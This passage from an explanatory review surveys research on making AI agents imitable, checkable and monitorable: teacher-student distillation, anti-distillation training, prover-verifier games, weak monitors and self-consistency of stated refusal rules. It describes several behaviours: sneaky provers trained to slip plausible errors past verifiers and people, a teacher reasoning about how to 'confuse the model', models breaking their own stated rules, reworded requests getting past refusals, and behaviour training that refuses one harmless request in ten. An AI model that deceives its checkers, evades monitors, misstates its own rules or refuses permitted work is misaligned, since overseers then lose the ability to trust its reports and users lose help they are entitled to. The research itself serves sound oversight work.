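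The limit is so large because the formula divides by the square of 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, an episode is effectively about 100 steps long, so the student has about 100 chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil about 100 further steps. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2020) gives an example in which the loss grows with the square of the episode length, so in the worst case a better proof can improve the formula only by a constant factor. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a version for rewards between 0 and 1. For the same divergence, its limit is about 71, when the largest possible gap is 100.

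Many teachers are far from the worst case. If the teacher always takes a definite action and the student departs from it once in 10,000 steps, about one episode in a hundred contains a departure. Even if each departure led to the full loss of 200, the average loss would be about 2. The formula gives a much higher figure because it also covers policies that act partly at random. If a teacher turns left 50% of the time and a student 50.7%, their divergence is also about 0.0001, but their choices differ about 70 times as often.

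The formula therefore gives a reason to reduce the divergence, but a developer can't use it to show that a particular divergence is small enough. To find out how well the student or the program performs, the developer has to run it.

### Restricting what the teacher can know

*RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) leaves the teacher's reward unchanged and limits the teacher's information instead. One encoder network turns the teacher's observation into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the student's. A single policy chooses actions based on the teacher's list during training and the student's list once deployed.

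The encoders learn to make the teacher's and student's lists similar when they describe the same moment in the simulation and different when they describe different moments. A fact that only the teacher can observe doesn't help with this, because nothing in the student's list corresponds to it, so the teacher's list tends to leave it out. Two further terms bring matching lists even closer together and keep changes in the encoders from disrupting the policy.

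In one test, Corners, the agent starts in the middle of a grid and has to reach a target in one of the four corners. Only the teacher observes which corner is correct. An ordinary teacher walks straight to it, so a student that copies it has to guess. With RAIL, the teacher has to search, as the student will. Mammadov and colleagues checked this by training a small network to predict the target from the teacher's list at the start of an episode. It was right 25.4% of the time, about as often as it would be by guessing. A similar network could always predict the agent's position, which the student also observes.

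They compared RAIL with the reward penalty of Messikommer and colleagues on Corners and three other tasks. In TunnelVision, the student sees only the three cells in front of it and must turn to find obstacles. In CollectHealth, it searches a room for boxes using first-person images. In QuarterCheetah, it controls a running robot but sees only half of each image. The first three rows of the table give success rates and the last gives returns.

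| Task | Reward penalty: teacher | Reward penalty: student | RAIL: teacher | RAIL: student | Unblocked RAIL: teacher | Unblocked RAIL: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 0.93 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| TunnelVision | 0.95 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| CollectHealth | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| QuarterCheetah | 963 | 721 | 2,628 | 2,510 | 2,283 | 1,899 |

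The penalty forces the teacher to compromise between doing the task well and being easy for the student to copy. In QuarterCheetah, that teacher scored less than half of the 2,187 that an unrestricted teacher scored, while RAIL's teacher lost nothing. Mammadov and colleagues ran both methods themselves, but they did search for a good penalty weight. A student trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no teacher, also solved Corners and TunnelVision perfectly, so RAIL's advantage over this simpler approach appears only in the two tasks with images.

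The last two columns show what happens when the task reward can change the encoders. RAIL normally prevents this by letting the gradient from the task reward update only the policy. In Corners, a teacher that knows the target reaches it sooner, so any change to its encoder that lets through information about the target raises the reward. Without the block, training makes such changes, and the policy comes to depend on numbers that the student's encoder can't produce. The teacher then performs as well as before, but the student fails. The matching objective discourages these leaks, but it wasn't strong enough to prevent them when they raised the reward. Mammadov and colleagues don't prove that the student can always reproduce the teacher's policy, even with the block.

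### Missing information and missing capacity

The students in these experiments lack information, whereas a three-rule program usually receives the same state as the agent but is too simple to do much with it. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students all the information their teachers had, the students proved capable of copying them. Every method compared with RAIL then produced students with perfect success in the first three tasks, and the gap in QuarterCheetah shrank to between 73 and 145 points.

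Both limits lead to averaging. A decision tree with four endpoints sorts all states into four groups and treats every state in a group alike, much as the maze student treats lava and path alike. But the algorithm that fits the tree can place the boundaries between groups where they matter most, while no amount of training will let the maze student tell lava from path.

RAIL's approach therefore helps little when the imitator is a small program. A developer could restrict a network to the two sensors that the racing program in an earlier section used, but the network could still combine them in ways that no three-line program can match. A penalty on divergence can be applied whether the limit is on what the student sees or on how complex its program is, because the penalty compares only outputs. Its success with camera-equipped students is only indirect evidence about programs, because a teacher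 can make up for much of what a student can't see by changing one habit, such as facing forward, while a limit of three rules affects every decision the agent makes.

One experiment by Li and colleagues comes closer to a limit on capacity. Their method keeps the teacher within a set distance of the student by strengthening a penalty when the teacher gets too far ahead and weakening it when the teacher is very close. They tested it on card and board games that require the student to remember what it has seen. Allowing a greater distance improved results in the easy versions of two games but worsened them in harder versions. They explain that the student's memory network couldn't retain enough in the harder games, so a teacher with more freedom behaved in ways the student couldn't imitate.

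Language models show both limits. Some methods show the teacher a correct solution that the student won't have. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a teacher with the solution rescued 77% of failed attempts, compared with 37% for the student. As in the maze, the student can only learn an average of what the teacher would write across the possible solutions. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that final performance tended to be lower when the extra information made the teacher diverge more from the student at the start.

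*Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) gives a teacher both the question and the solution and has it write an explanation. The teacher's reward is higher when the explanation makes the solution more probable for the student. But some text can make a solution more probable without containing any reasoning the student could learn, so a KL term requires each step to be plausible to a student that has seen only the question and the earlier steps. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), the teacher instead practises completing the student's unfinished reasoning.

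### Language models that are easier or harder to copy

When a large language model teaches a smaller one that reads the same questions, the student mainly lacks capacity. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, adjust how well such students learn by giving a finished teacher some further training with this reward:

R_task − β · KL(π‖π_original) + η · KL(π‖π_small)

R_task rewards correct answers, and the second term keeps the model π close to the original teacher. The last term measures π's distance from a small model that represents future students. Training rewards the teacher for staying close to the small model if η (eta) is negative, which should make the teacher easier to distill, and for moving away if η is positive.

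Zhan and colleagues applied this to two teachers, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They then distilled each teacher into a student from the same family with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy on fairly hard math problems. Before distillation, the students scored 0.526 (Qwen) and 0.413 (Gemma).

| Teacher's extra training | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Gemma teacher | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
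| None | 0.625 | 0.502 | 0.639 | 0.495 |
| η = −1 (easier to distill) | 0.663 | 0.615 | 0.656 | 0.523 |
| η = 1 (harder to distill) | 0.651 | 0.215 | 0.649 | 0.165 |

Part of the students' gain at η = −1 may come from having a more accurate teacher, since the extra training also rewarded correct answers. But accuracy can't explain the last row, where the teachers were also more accurate than the originals, yet their students did much worse than before they were taught.

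Divergence doesn't fully explain the results either. With η = −1, the average divergence between student and teacher on these problems fell from 0.208 to 0.166 for Qwen but rose from 0.117 to 0.129 for Gemma, whose student still improved. The share of problems on which the teacher's probabilities favoured a student's wrong solution over its correct one fell in both families, from 36.3% to 31.6% for Qwen and from 22.8% to 18.4% for Gemma. A student can apparently learn more from a teacher that diverges slightly more from it but is better at judging its work. Closeness and distillability are therefore different properties even when the student is a language model, and penalising divergence may not make a teacher easier to learn from.

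The output of a teacher that is hard to distill can also look odd to a human reader. Zhan and colleagues gave such teachers a problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, and the problem asks how much she earns a day. The Gemma teacher correctly answered $18, then mentioned the Swahili word for eggs, the chemical symbol for gold and the Fibonacci sequence. The Qwen teacher also answered correctly, but its reasoning included a plan to add numbers that would "confuse the model". One of its students also reached $18, then kept rechecking the answer.

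### An accurate teacher that was too brief

A teacher can become harder to learn from even when training doesn't reward that. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, one with a penalty on long answers. The ordinary version averaged 58.98 across ten mathematics benchmarks. The penalized version averaged 58.92, and its answers were about 14% shorter.

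Each version then taught a student with half as many parameters. The students wrote their own solutions, and training reinforced the correct ones, giving more credit to words to which the teacher assigned relatively high probability. The ordinary teacher's student scored 58.96, almost the same as its teacher, and the brief teacher's student scored 56.88. The same student model scored 57.40 after reinforcement learning without a teacher, so using the brief teacher seems to have made the result slightly worse.

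Wang and colleagues suggest that the brief teacher's preferences discouraged intermediate steps that the smaller model still needed. On one competition, the 2026 AIME, the brief teacher scored higher than the other teacher (50.00 against 49.06), but its student scored lower than the other teacher's student (43.85 against 49.06). The study compared only one pair of teachers, and a difference of two points could partly be chance. If the result holds up, a reward for short descriptions could conflict with a reward for being easy to copy.

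### The commercial case against being easy to copy

AI companies have a reason to choose a positive η. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, private data and rare expertise, and a rival that can distill the model gets much of the benefit without paying for them. Zhan and colleagues present their method partly as a way to protect this investment. This protection would take little computing, since adjusting the Qwen teacher took about 142 hours of processor time, less than the 197 hours for one run of the distillation method they used.

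The protection may be weaker than the collapse of the students suggests. This kind of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, and a company selling access to a model can keep those private. A rival would more often have to work from the text alone, and could remove the distractions or train only on the final answers.

If a small program can match an agent, a rival with access to the agent could extract that program just as the developer does, and would need fewer recorded actions if the program is simpler. A company could keep the imitable agent for internal use and sell a version that resists distillation, but the program would then describe an agent that the company's customers aren't using.

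## Solutions that a weaker model can check or continue

A weaker model can help people oversee an agent without learning to copy it. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model that can't solve a problem may still be able to check a solution to it. Developers can reward a strong model for legibility rather than distillability by rewarding solutions that a weaker model can check, or reasoning that a weaker model can take over and finish.

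### Helpful and sneaky provers

In a prover-verifier game, a strong model called the prover writes a solution, and a weaker model called the verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. Anil and colleagues introduced these games in 2021 for yes-or-no classification tasks. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to language models that solve math problems in words. The prover is instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one.

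The sneaky role is meant to improve the verifier. A verifier trained only on ordinary mistakes might give high scores to any neat, confident solution, and the helpful prover could then learn to write that way instead of clearly.

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions. Completeness means that, for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Neither condition is very useful alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound. Kirchner and colleagues prove that if a prover could be any function, the game would reach an equilibrium exactly when both conditions hold. Real networks can't meet either condition perfectly, and training isn't guaranteed to reach the equilibrium, so the researchers looked for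 high rates of success against a limited set of attacks.

Each round of training has two phases. First, a fresh copy of the verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. Then the verifier is held fixed while a fresh copy of the prover is trained in both roles by reinforcement learning. The next verifier trains on the solutions that fooled this one, so the same tricks are unlikely to fool it.

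The prover's reward depends on V′, which is the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of attempts at the same problem in the same role:

| Verifier's score | Helpful, correct | Helpful, incorrect | Sneaky, correct | Sneaky, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | +V′ | −V′ | −V′ | +V′ |
| Average or below | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

A correct solution that the verifier scores as less convincing than average earns −1, the same as an incorrect one, so the helpful prover can't earn a positive reward through correctness alone.

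Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, which fits their theory better but worked worse. The two roles quickly developed different styles, and they suspect the verifier then learned to recognize the style instead of checking the mathematics. With the reward in the table, a very small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round but did little better than guessing in the last round.

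The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the main verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's. The problems were grade-school word problems with known answers. In one, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9, then wrote that five times 9 is 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three and reached 75. Its calculations were otherwise correct, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would miss the error.

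The verifier's size relative to the prover matters. With a verifier a tenth as large as the prover, training was unstable and the prover produced repetitive filler about defining "useful concepts". A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the prover solved problems well but its solutions weren't very legible. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier can't check solutions at all, and that a prover can too easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. They didn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

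### The legibility tax

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

The researchers tested legibility by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Excluding four people who did no better than chance left 15,983 judgements. According to OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the prover trained only for correctness as on less optimized ones. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds of the game. By the end, its solutions were as legible as those of the original model, which had learned from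 human-written derivations, and it solved many more problems.

This result was surprising because the prover had been trained with a small language model in place of human judges of clarity, yet the benefit carried over to people. The evidence is narrow, though. The contractors saw only problems for which the provers had produced both correct and incorrect solutions, which excluded about a third of the problems in each round. The time limit also meant that the study tested only quick checking, and people with ten minutes per problem might have checked the long solutions much better.

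The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot, though the evidence for this is weaker. In a pilot study, ten people had a minute for each solution, and their accuracy fell from round to round. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. If the effect is real, the game trains the same network to write clearly or deceive skillfully, depending on its instructions.

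The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two accuracies at 60% and 80%. For the same result, OpenAI says the helpful prover kept half of the improvement from training for correctness alone, which implies that the original model solved about 40% of the problems.

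Part of the legibility tax probably arises because a language model works out its answer by writing, so a rule about how the writing should look also limits how the model can think. A person would have the same difficulty if they had to solve a problem by writing a finished proof, with no scrap paper. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into something people can check. They add that direct pressure on the reasoning might also encourage a model to hide its intentions. This objection applies to penalties on written reasoning generally.

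### Separating the answer from the proof

Kim and Lee tried this suggestion. In their decoupled game, a solver trains only for correctness and then stays fixed. A translator receives the problem and the solver's working, and rewrites the working as a solution that is easy to check. Training requires the translator to be faithful, which means only that its final answer must match the solver's. A sneaky translator, which also receives the correct answer, writes convincing arguments for wrong answers. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, as before.

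They also changed the definition of completeness, so that the verifier has to accept every solution with a correct answer, but not every solution has to have one. A model can reasonably fail some problems and still give clear proofs for the others. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to argue for the wrong answer, and the system depends on the verifier to reject it.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, an older model with 7 billion parameters, for the solver and translators, and a model with 1.5 billion for the verifier. The solver answered 57.0% of the 1,024 grade-school test problems correctly and the translator 56.9%, a difference of about one problem. The translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time. The helpful prover in Kim and Lee's own version of the original game scored only 22.3%.

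The 22.3% probably overstates the tax. Kim and Lee used different models from Kirchner and colleagues, gave the sneaky prover the correct answers, and stopped the original game after four rounds because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. Their prover also had to write its proof without working the problem out first, which they concede could be another main cause of the low score. If so, letting an ordinary prover reason privately first might recover much of the loss without a separate translator.

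It is also unclear how much legibility the translator gained, because Kim and Lee didn't test its solutions on people. They report that the solutions became shorter and more structured. In one of their examples, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many the next, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the translator's solution gives 42 books for the first day, calculates 3 × 42 = 126 for the second, and then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but answers 126. Neither solution includes the addition, the one step that would show which is correct, so a reader has to do it to know which to accept. The verifier may have learned to do this sum itself, in which case it didn't need to favor solutions that included it.

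The translation also provides little evidence of how the solver reached its answer. The translator is instructed to keep the solver's reasoning, but its reward depends only on the final answer and the verifier's score. Suppose the solver makes two mistakes that cancel out, or reproduces a memorized answer from a similar problem. A translator that wrote a correct derivation of the same answer would earn full reward, even though the solver never made that calculation. This does no harm to someone who only needs to know how many books the library lent, but it matters to someone who wants to predict whether the solver will get the next problem right, because the solver's mistakes won't always cancel out.

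### Reasoning that a weaker model can continue

Another way to test legibility is to interrupt a strong model's reasoning and have a weaker model finish the problem. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* calls the weaker model's success transfer utility. The measurement starts from a problem that the strong model solved correctly. A weak model receives the first few sentences of the strong model's reasoning and continues to an answer, then does the same with a few more sentences, and so on to the end. Averaging the results gives

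transfer utility = the average, over all cut-off points x, of the weak model's accuracy after reading the first x% of the reasoning

A strong model that skips steps tends to score badly, because the weak model can't fill them in. A strong model could score well by stating the answer in its first sentence, so a second measure records where in the text the weak model first succeeds and how evenly those points are spread. The rankings were similar when everything after the answer's first appearance was left out, so early answers don't explain most of the differences between models.

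The study covers 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. The two weak models had 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh in transfer utility. The table shows seven of the 12 models. Its last column comes from a separate test, in which the larger weak model acted as a monitor and judged whether whole solutions to math problems were correct.

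| Model | Accuracy | Place in transfer utility | Share of its wrong math solutions that the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11th | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9th | 52% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1st | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3rd | 81% |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12th | 53% |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4th | 85% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7th | 72% |

Overall, accuracy and transfer utility had a correlation of −0.39, where −1 would mean that the more accurate model always transfers worse and 0 would mean no relationship. This is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it may appear, because although the paper gives a narrow margin of error (−0.42 to −0.36), it covers only 12 models, and a different 12 could give a different result. Ranking these models by their overall accuracy and transfer utility gives a correlation of only about −0.17. Kimi-K2-Thinking came third in accuracy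 and first in transfer utility, so a model can do well on both.

Length explains only part of the pattern. Models that wrote more tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.68, probably because longer reasoning leaves fewer gaps. GPT-OSS-120B writes concisely and repeats itself less than any other model in the study. Like the brief teacher in the previous section, it may leave out steps that a weaker model needs. But the negative correlation with accuracy barely changed when the study controlled for length.

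Current training may do little to improve transfer utility. Reward models are networks that score a language model's outputs during training. The study tested two that score whole answers and one that scores each step, using problems that all 12 models had solved. Their scores had almost no relationship with transfer utility, so training a model to raise them does not directly reward reasoning that a weaker model can use.

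### When transfer utility predicts successful monitoring

Transfer utility measures how well weak models continue from correct solutions, but an overseer needs a monitor to catch wrong ones. The study therefore tested whether transfer utility predicts how well a monitor catches wrong solutions. It used two kinds of wrong solutions: natural failures on problems that most of the models got wrong, and correct solutions into which another language model had inserted a mistake.

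In mathematics, transfer utility predicted a monitor's precision well, meaning the share of flagged solutions that were wrong. With the 3.8-billion-parameter monitor, the correlation was 0.90 for inserted mistakes and 0.87 for natural ones, falling to 0.84 and 0.48 after adjusting for length. The monitor caught 77% of the mistakes inserted into GPT-OSS-120B's solutions but only 35% of the mistakes GPT-OSS-120B made itself. Tests with inserted mistakes can therefore make a model look much easier to monitor than it is, although the natural mistakes also came from harder problems.

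On logic puzzles with inserted mistakes, higher transfer utility went with fewer false alarms, but the monitor didn't catch more of the mistakes. On the science questions, no relationship remained after adjusting for length, and the monitors did little better than guessing. Their average accuracies were between 51% and 57% when right and wrong solutions counted equally. This may be because a reader can check a line of algebra from the lines above it, but a false claim about a chemical reaction can look reasonable to someone who doesn't know the chemistry. *Trust but Verify* (2026), in which one language model questions another over several rounds, fits this explanation. Its strong results on the same set of science questions came in chemistry and physics, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the answers.

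Even in mathematics, the monitor has to be good enough. The 1-billion-parameter monitor did no better than guessing, and it caught fewer inserted mistakes when transfer utility was higher (a correlation of −0.75). This may be because such a weak monitor treats clear, complete writing as a sign of correctness, as people sometimes do.

Transfer utility also has no counterpart to soundness. It measures how much a strong model's correct reasoning helps a weak model, so the strong model can score well even if its wrong arguments are just as easy to follow and convincing. The prover-verifier game includes a sneaky prover to address this. The study's evidence is also only correlational, so it doesn't establish that training a model for transfer utility would make it easier to monitor.

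Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, did train models for something very close to it. They cut off a model's reasoning at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and had a smaller model, the receiver, finish it. Apart from a small term for correct formatting, the reward was

0.1 · (1 if the model's own answer is correct) + 1 · (1 if the receiver's answer is correct)

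With this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 77.0% accuracy on a standard set of math problems, compared with 76.2% for training on correct answers alone. The receiver's success also rose throughout. With training on correct answers alone, the receiver's success fell in the later stages while the model's accuracy held steady. Solutions in the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues similarly became harder to read.

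Rewarding transfer therefore didn't lower this model's accuracy, but two other results suggest that it can. A Llama model reached 45.0% with the transfer reward and 50.0% without it, though when scored on its most common answer out of 64 attempts per problem, it did better with the reward (63.4% against 59.8%). When the Qwen model trained with a Llama receiver instead of a smaller Qwen, its accuracy was only 74.0%. Reasoning that suits one receiver may not suit another, so it may not suit human readers either. Lee and colleagues didn't test people or monitors, and their reward alone doesn't distinguish useful steps from an answer stated early.

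### What a successful check establishes

The best checks can show that an answer is right without requiring trust in whoever produced it. Suppose a model multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the product C. Freivalds' check is much faster than repeating the multiplication. It multiplies B by a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times the same column. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five independent checks, however the model chose its error.

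Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study checks that a person carries out on a model's claims. They call the aim "verifiability without transparency", because the person can decide whether to accept a claim without knowing how the model arrived at it. Their guarantee requires a limit on how often each check passes a false claim, and that limit has to come from the task. In a conference schedule with 100 requirements, a single clash may violate only one of them, so checking ten at random would miss it nine times out of ten. More checks catch more errors, but they also give even a careful person more chances to make a mistake. Someone who carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, and rejects a claim if any check fails, would wrongly reject about 10% of true claims over five checks.

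The verifiers that Kirchner and colleagues trained come with no such limit. They became harder to fool in the attacks the researchers tried, but some solutions might still fool them. Training them also required problems with known answers, and many of an agent's decisions, such as whether to interrupt a customer with a question, have no agreed answer.

Even a perfect check doesn't show how the model reached its answer, and written reasoning helps less with this than its readability suggests. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's reasoning mattered by restarting the model 50 times from before and after it. A step was important if writing it made the model much more likely to reach its final answer. In one solution, two steps looked almost the same, each suggesting a possible error. The first made no difference, while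 the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then trained other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. Of the steps these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important in solutions with wrong answers, but only 8% to 16% were important in solutions with correct answers. So a reader learns least about which steps made the difference in correct solutions, which are the ones a verifier accepts. A step can be logically necessary without being important in this sense, if the model would almost certainly have written it anyway. A valid proof can therefore be a poor guide to what the model might have done differently.

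Checkability also doesn't make an agent simple or predictable. Thousands of different programs may pass every test for a coding task, and a verifier would be right to accept any of them. An overseer who knows this still can't tell which program a coding agent will write next, or whether it will choose among them for speed, from habit or for some purpose that the tests don't cover. A predictable agent can also be hard to check. The agent in an earlier section that always holds the same shares is completely predictable, yet nobody can easily check whether holding was the best decision on a given day.

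## Behaviour that follows the agent's own stated rule

A rule in plain language can serve as a short program for predicting an agent's behaviour, with the reader carrying out its instructions. Suppose a language model's stated rule is to withhold private people's personal data but answer general questions about privacy. A person or another model can apply this rule to a new request and predict whether the model will refuse.

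When an overseer asks an agent for its rule, the agent chooses the imitator it will be compared with, and a much better one may exist. The distance Δ in the first section instead compares the agent with the best program in a class. A rule in words is also more open to interpretation than a decision tree in code, because two readers can disagree about whether a request is "harmful" and so make different predictions from the same rule.

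Without special training, models often break the rules they state. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models how they handle 45 categories of harmful request, then tested them on such requests in separate conversations. On average, Llama-3.3-70B's responses matched its rules 24.5% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.1's 29.4% and GPT-4.1's 54.5%. The reasoning model o4-mini reached 80%, but it gave no testable rule for 29% of the categories, which its score excludes. In most violations, a model that had claimed to refuse every request in a category then helped with one. Rewording the requests made this much more common. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 66% of the original harmful requests but only 14% of the reworded ones.

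### Changing the rule or changing the behaviour

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train models to bring their rules and their behaviour together. The name is short for self-consistency training with reinforcement learning. The model receives two prompts separately. One asks for its rule on some kind of request, and the other is a request of that kind. A consistency score φ(e, y) measures how well the rule e fits the response y, and training changes the model's weights in proportion to

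φ(e, y) · [ ∇ log p(e | question about the rule) + ∇ log p(y | request) ]

Each ∇ term is the direction that makes a piece of text more likely. The term with e makes the model more likely to state a rule that fits its response, and the term with y makes it more likely to give a response that fits its rule. In practice, the model writes several rules and several responses at each step, and training reinforces those that score above average.

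Developers can use either term alone. Explanation training uses only the term with e, so it improves the description of a policy that is meant to stay the same. This resembles distillation, and an agent that was hard to imitate stays just as hard to imitate. Behaviour training uses only the term with y, and it rewards the agent for being easy for its stated rule to imitate.

Behaviour training and explanation training can earn the same score with opposite results. In one example, a user asks a model to read university applicants' personal statements for "cultural fit" and point out minority candidates who might struggle with the program's traditional values. The original model's rule forbids content that promotes discrimination, but the model offers to help, so the consistency score is 0. After behaviour training, the model refuses and the score is 1. After explanation training, the model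 still offers to help, but its rule now forbids only things like suicide instructions, recipes for explosives and the home addresses of public figures. The score is again 1, although the judges had instructions to reject any rule that didn't address the topic of the request.

### Coins with hidden biases

In their first experiment, Pres and colleagues used explanation training in a setting where they could calculate the score exactly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write out flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. For 50 coins, the model also learned to state that probability in a one-line Python function. For the other 50, it saw only flips. They then used Self-CTRL to train the model's statements about 40 of the coins it had seen only as flips, leaving ten for testing.

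If the model writes h heads and t tails and states a probability p, the score is

φ = [ h · log(p) + t · log(1 − p) ] / (h + t)

Suppose the model writes 70 heads and 30 tails. Stating a 0.5 probability of heads scores −0.69, stating 0.9 scores −0.76, and stating 0.7 scores −0.61, the highest possible. The model therefore scores best by stating the probability it actually uses, and nobody has to supply the right answer. A further penalty kept the flips themselves from changing.

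Pres and colleagues measured success by R², which is 1 if every stated probability matches the model's own flips and 0 if the statements are no better than giving the average for every coin. On the ten test coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model trained on the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62, so training on the model's own flips worked about as well as training on the correct answers. Since the test coins' probabilities were evenly spaced, an R² of 0.64 implies a typical error of about 0.15, down from about 0.22. An error of 0.15 is still large for a rule that consists of one number, and the result comes from ten coins and one training run.

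### Rules about refusing requests

The second experiment used rules in ordinary language. The same Llama model had to describe, in two or three sentences, what it would and wouldn't write in response to a category of request, such as requests involving personal information. This length limit serves the same purpose as the size limit on the program class G.

No formula can score such a rule, so the original Llama model also judged each response eight times, four times under instructions to favour a moral theory such as utilitarianism and four times under instructions to reject one. Pres and colleagues expected these judgments to agree more when the rule was precise than when it was vague. They first asked the model how likely a response was under the rule, but the answers varied too little to be useful for training, so they asked whether the response complied with the rule instead. They consider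 this change their biggest limitation. Complying with a rule is a weaker condition than being predictable from it. For example, a model can either answer a question about locks or refuse to answer it and still comply with a rule against giving instructions for theft.

Three tests followed. In the first, an auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each rule and wrote new requests close to its boundary, and Pres and colleagues checked whether the model refused those the rule forbade. In the second, the auditor predicted the model's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without the rule. They scored the benefit of the rule with a measure from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*:

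gain = (accuracy with the rule − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

The gain is 1 if the rule removes every error and negative if it makes predictions worse. The third test was HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, where the model fails if it helps. Pres and colleagues also counted refusals of 300 harmless requests from real conversations.

| Training | Refused when its rule forbade the request | Gain from reading the rule | HarmBench failures | Harmless requests refused |
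|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | −0.09 | 15.0% | 1% |
| Explanation | 92% | 0.81 | below 15.0% | 3% |
| Both equally | 91% | 0.66 | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behaviour | 62% | −0.29 | 0.5% | 10% |

Explanation training raised the auditor's success on the first test from 36% to 92%. But the auditor wrote its requests from each model's own rules, so the models faced different requests. After explanation training, the model's rule on existential risks forbade instructions for creating a deadly pandemic, and the auditor asked how to engineer a dangerous virus. After behaviour training, the corresponding rule forbade designs for superintelligent AI, and the auditor asked for the blueprint of a system that improves itself beyond human control. It is much easier to guess that a model will refuse the request about the virus.

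The second test avoids this problem because every model received the same requests. The gain of 0.81 means the rule raised the auditor's accuracy from 73% to about 95%. Narrow rules probably helped here too. Without a rule, the auditor may expect too many refusals, and a rule that forbids only grave crimes corrects this. An overseer would want to know, even if the news is unwelcome, that a model will help with nearly anything else.

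Behaviour training cut HarmBench failures from 15.0% to 0.5%, but refusals rose. Pres and colleagues call the rise small, though refusing one harmless request in ten is a lot for a product people use every day. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed within about two points of the original.

### Predictable without the rule

The negative gain after behaviour training seems odd, because this is the training that rewards the model for following its rule. Part of the reason is that behaviour training made the model more predictable even to an auditor who never saw the rule. That auditor's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, while explanation training left it almost unchanged at 73.2%.

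Pres and colleagues trace this to vague rules. Behaviour training didn't make the model's descriptions of itself more specific, and a model can follow a vague rule to avoid harmful content by behaving like a typical, cautious assistant. The auditor already expects that behaviour, so its predictions improve even though it learns nothing from the rule. A comparison model supports this explanation. It was trained with no stated rule and rewarded for responses that a judge thought the model would endorse, and the auditor's unaided accuracy rose even further, to 81.5%.

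By the formula's measure, behaviour training did make the agent easier to imitate, but the imitator was the auditor's own idea of how a well-behaved assistant acts. The auditor is a large language model, and its idea can't be written down in three sentences. An overseer who shares that idea still benefits, at least while the agent is handling ordinary requests.

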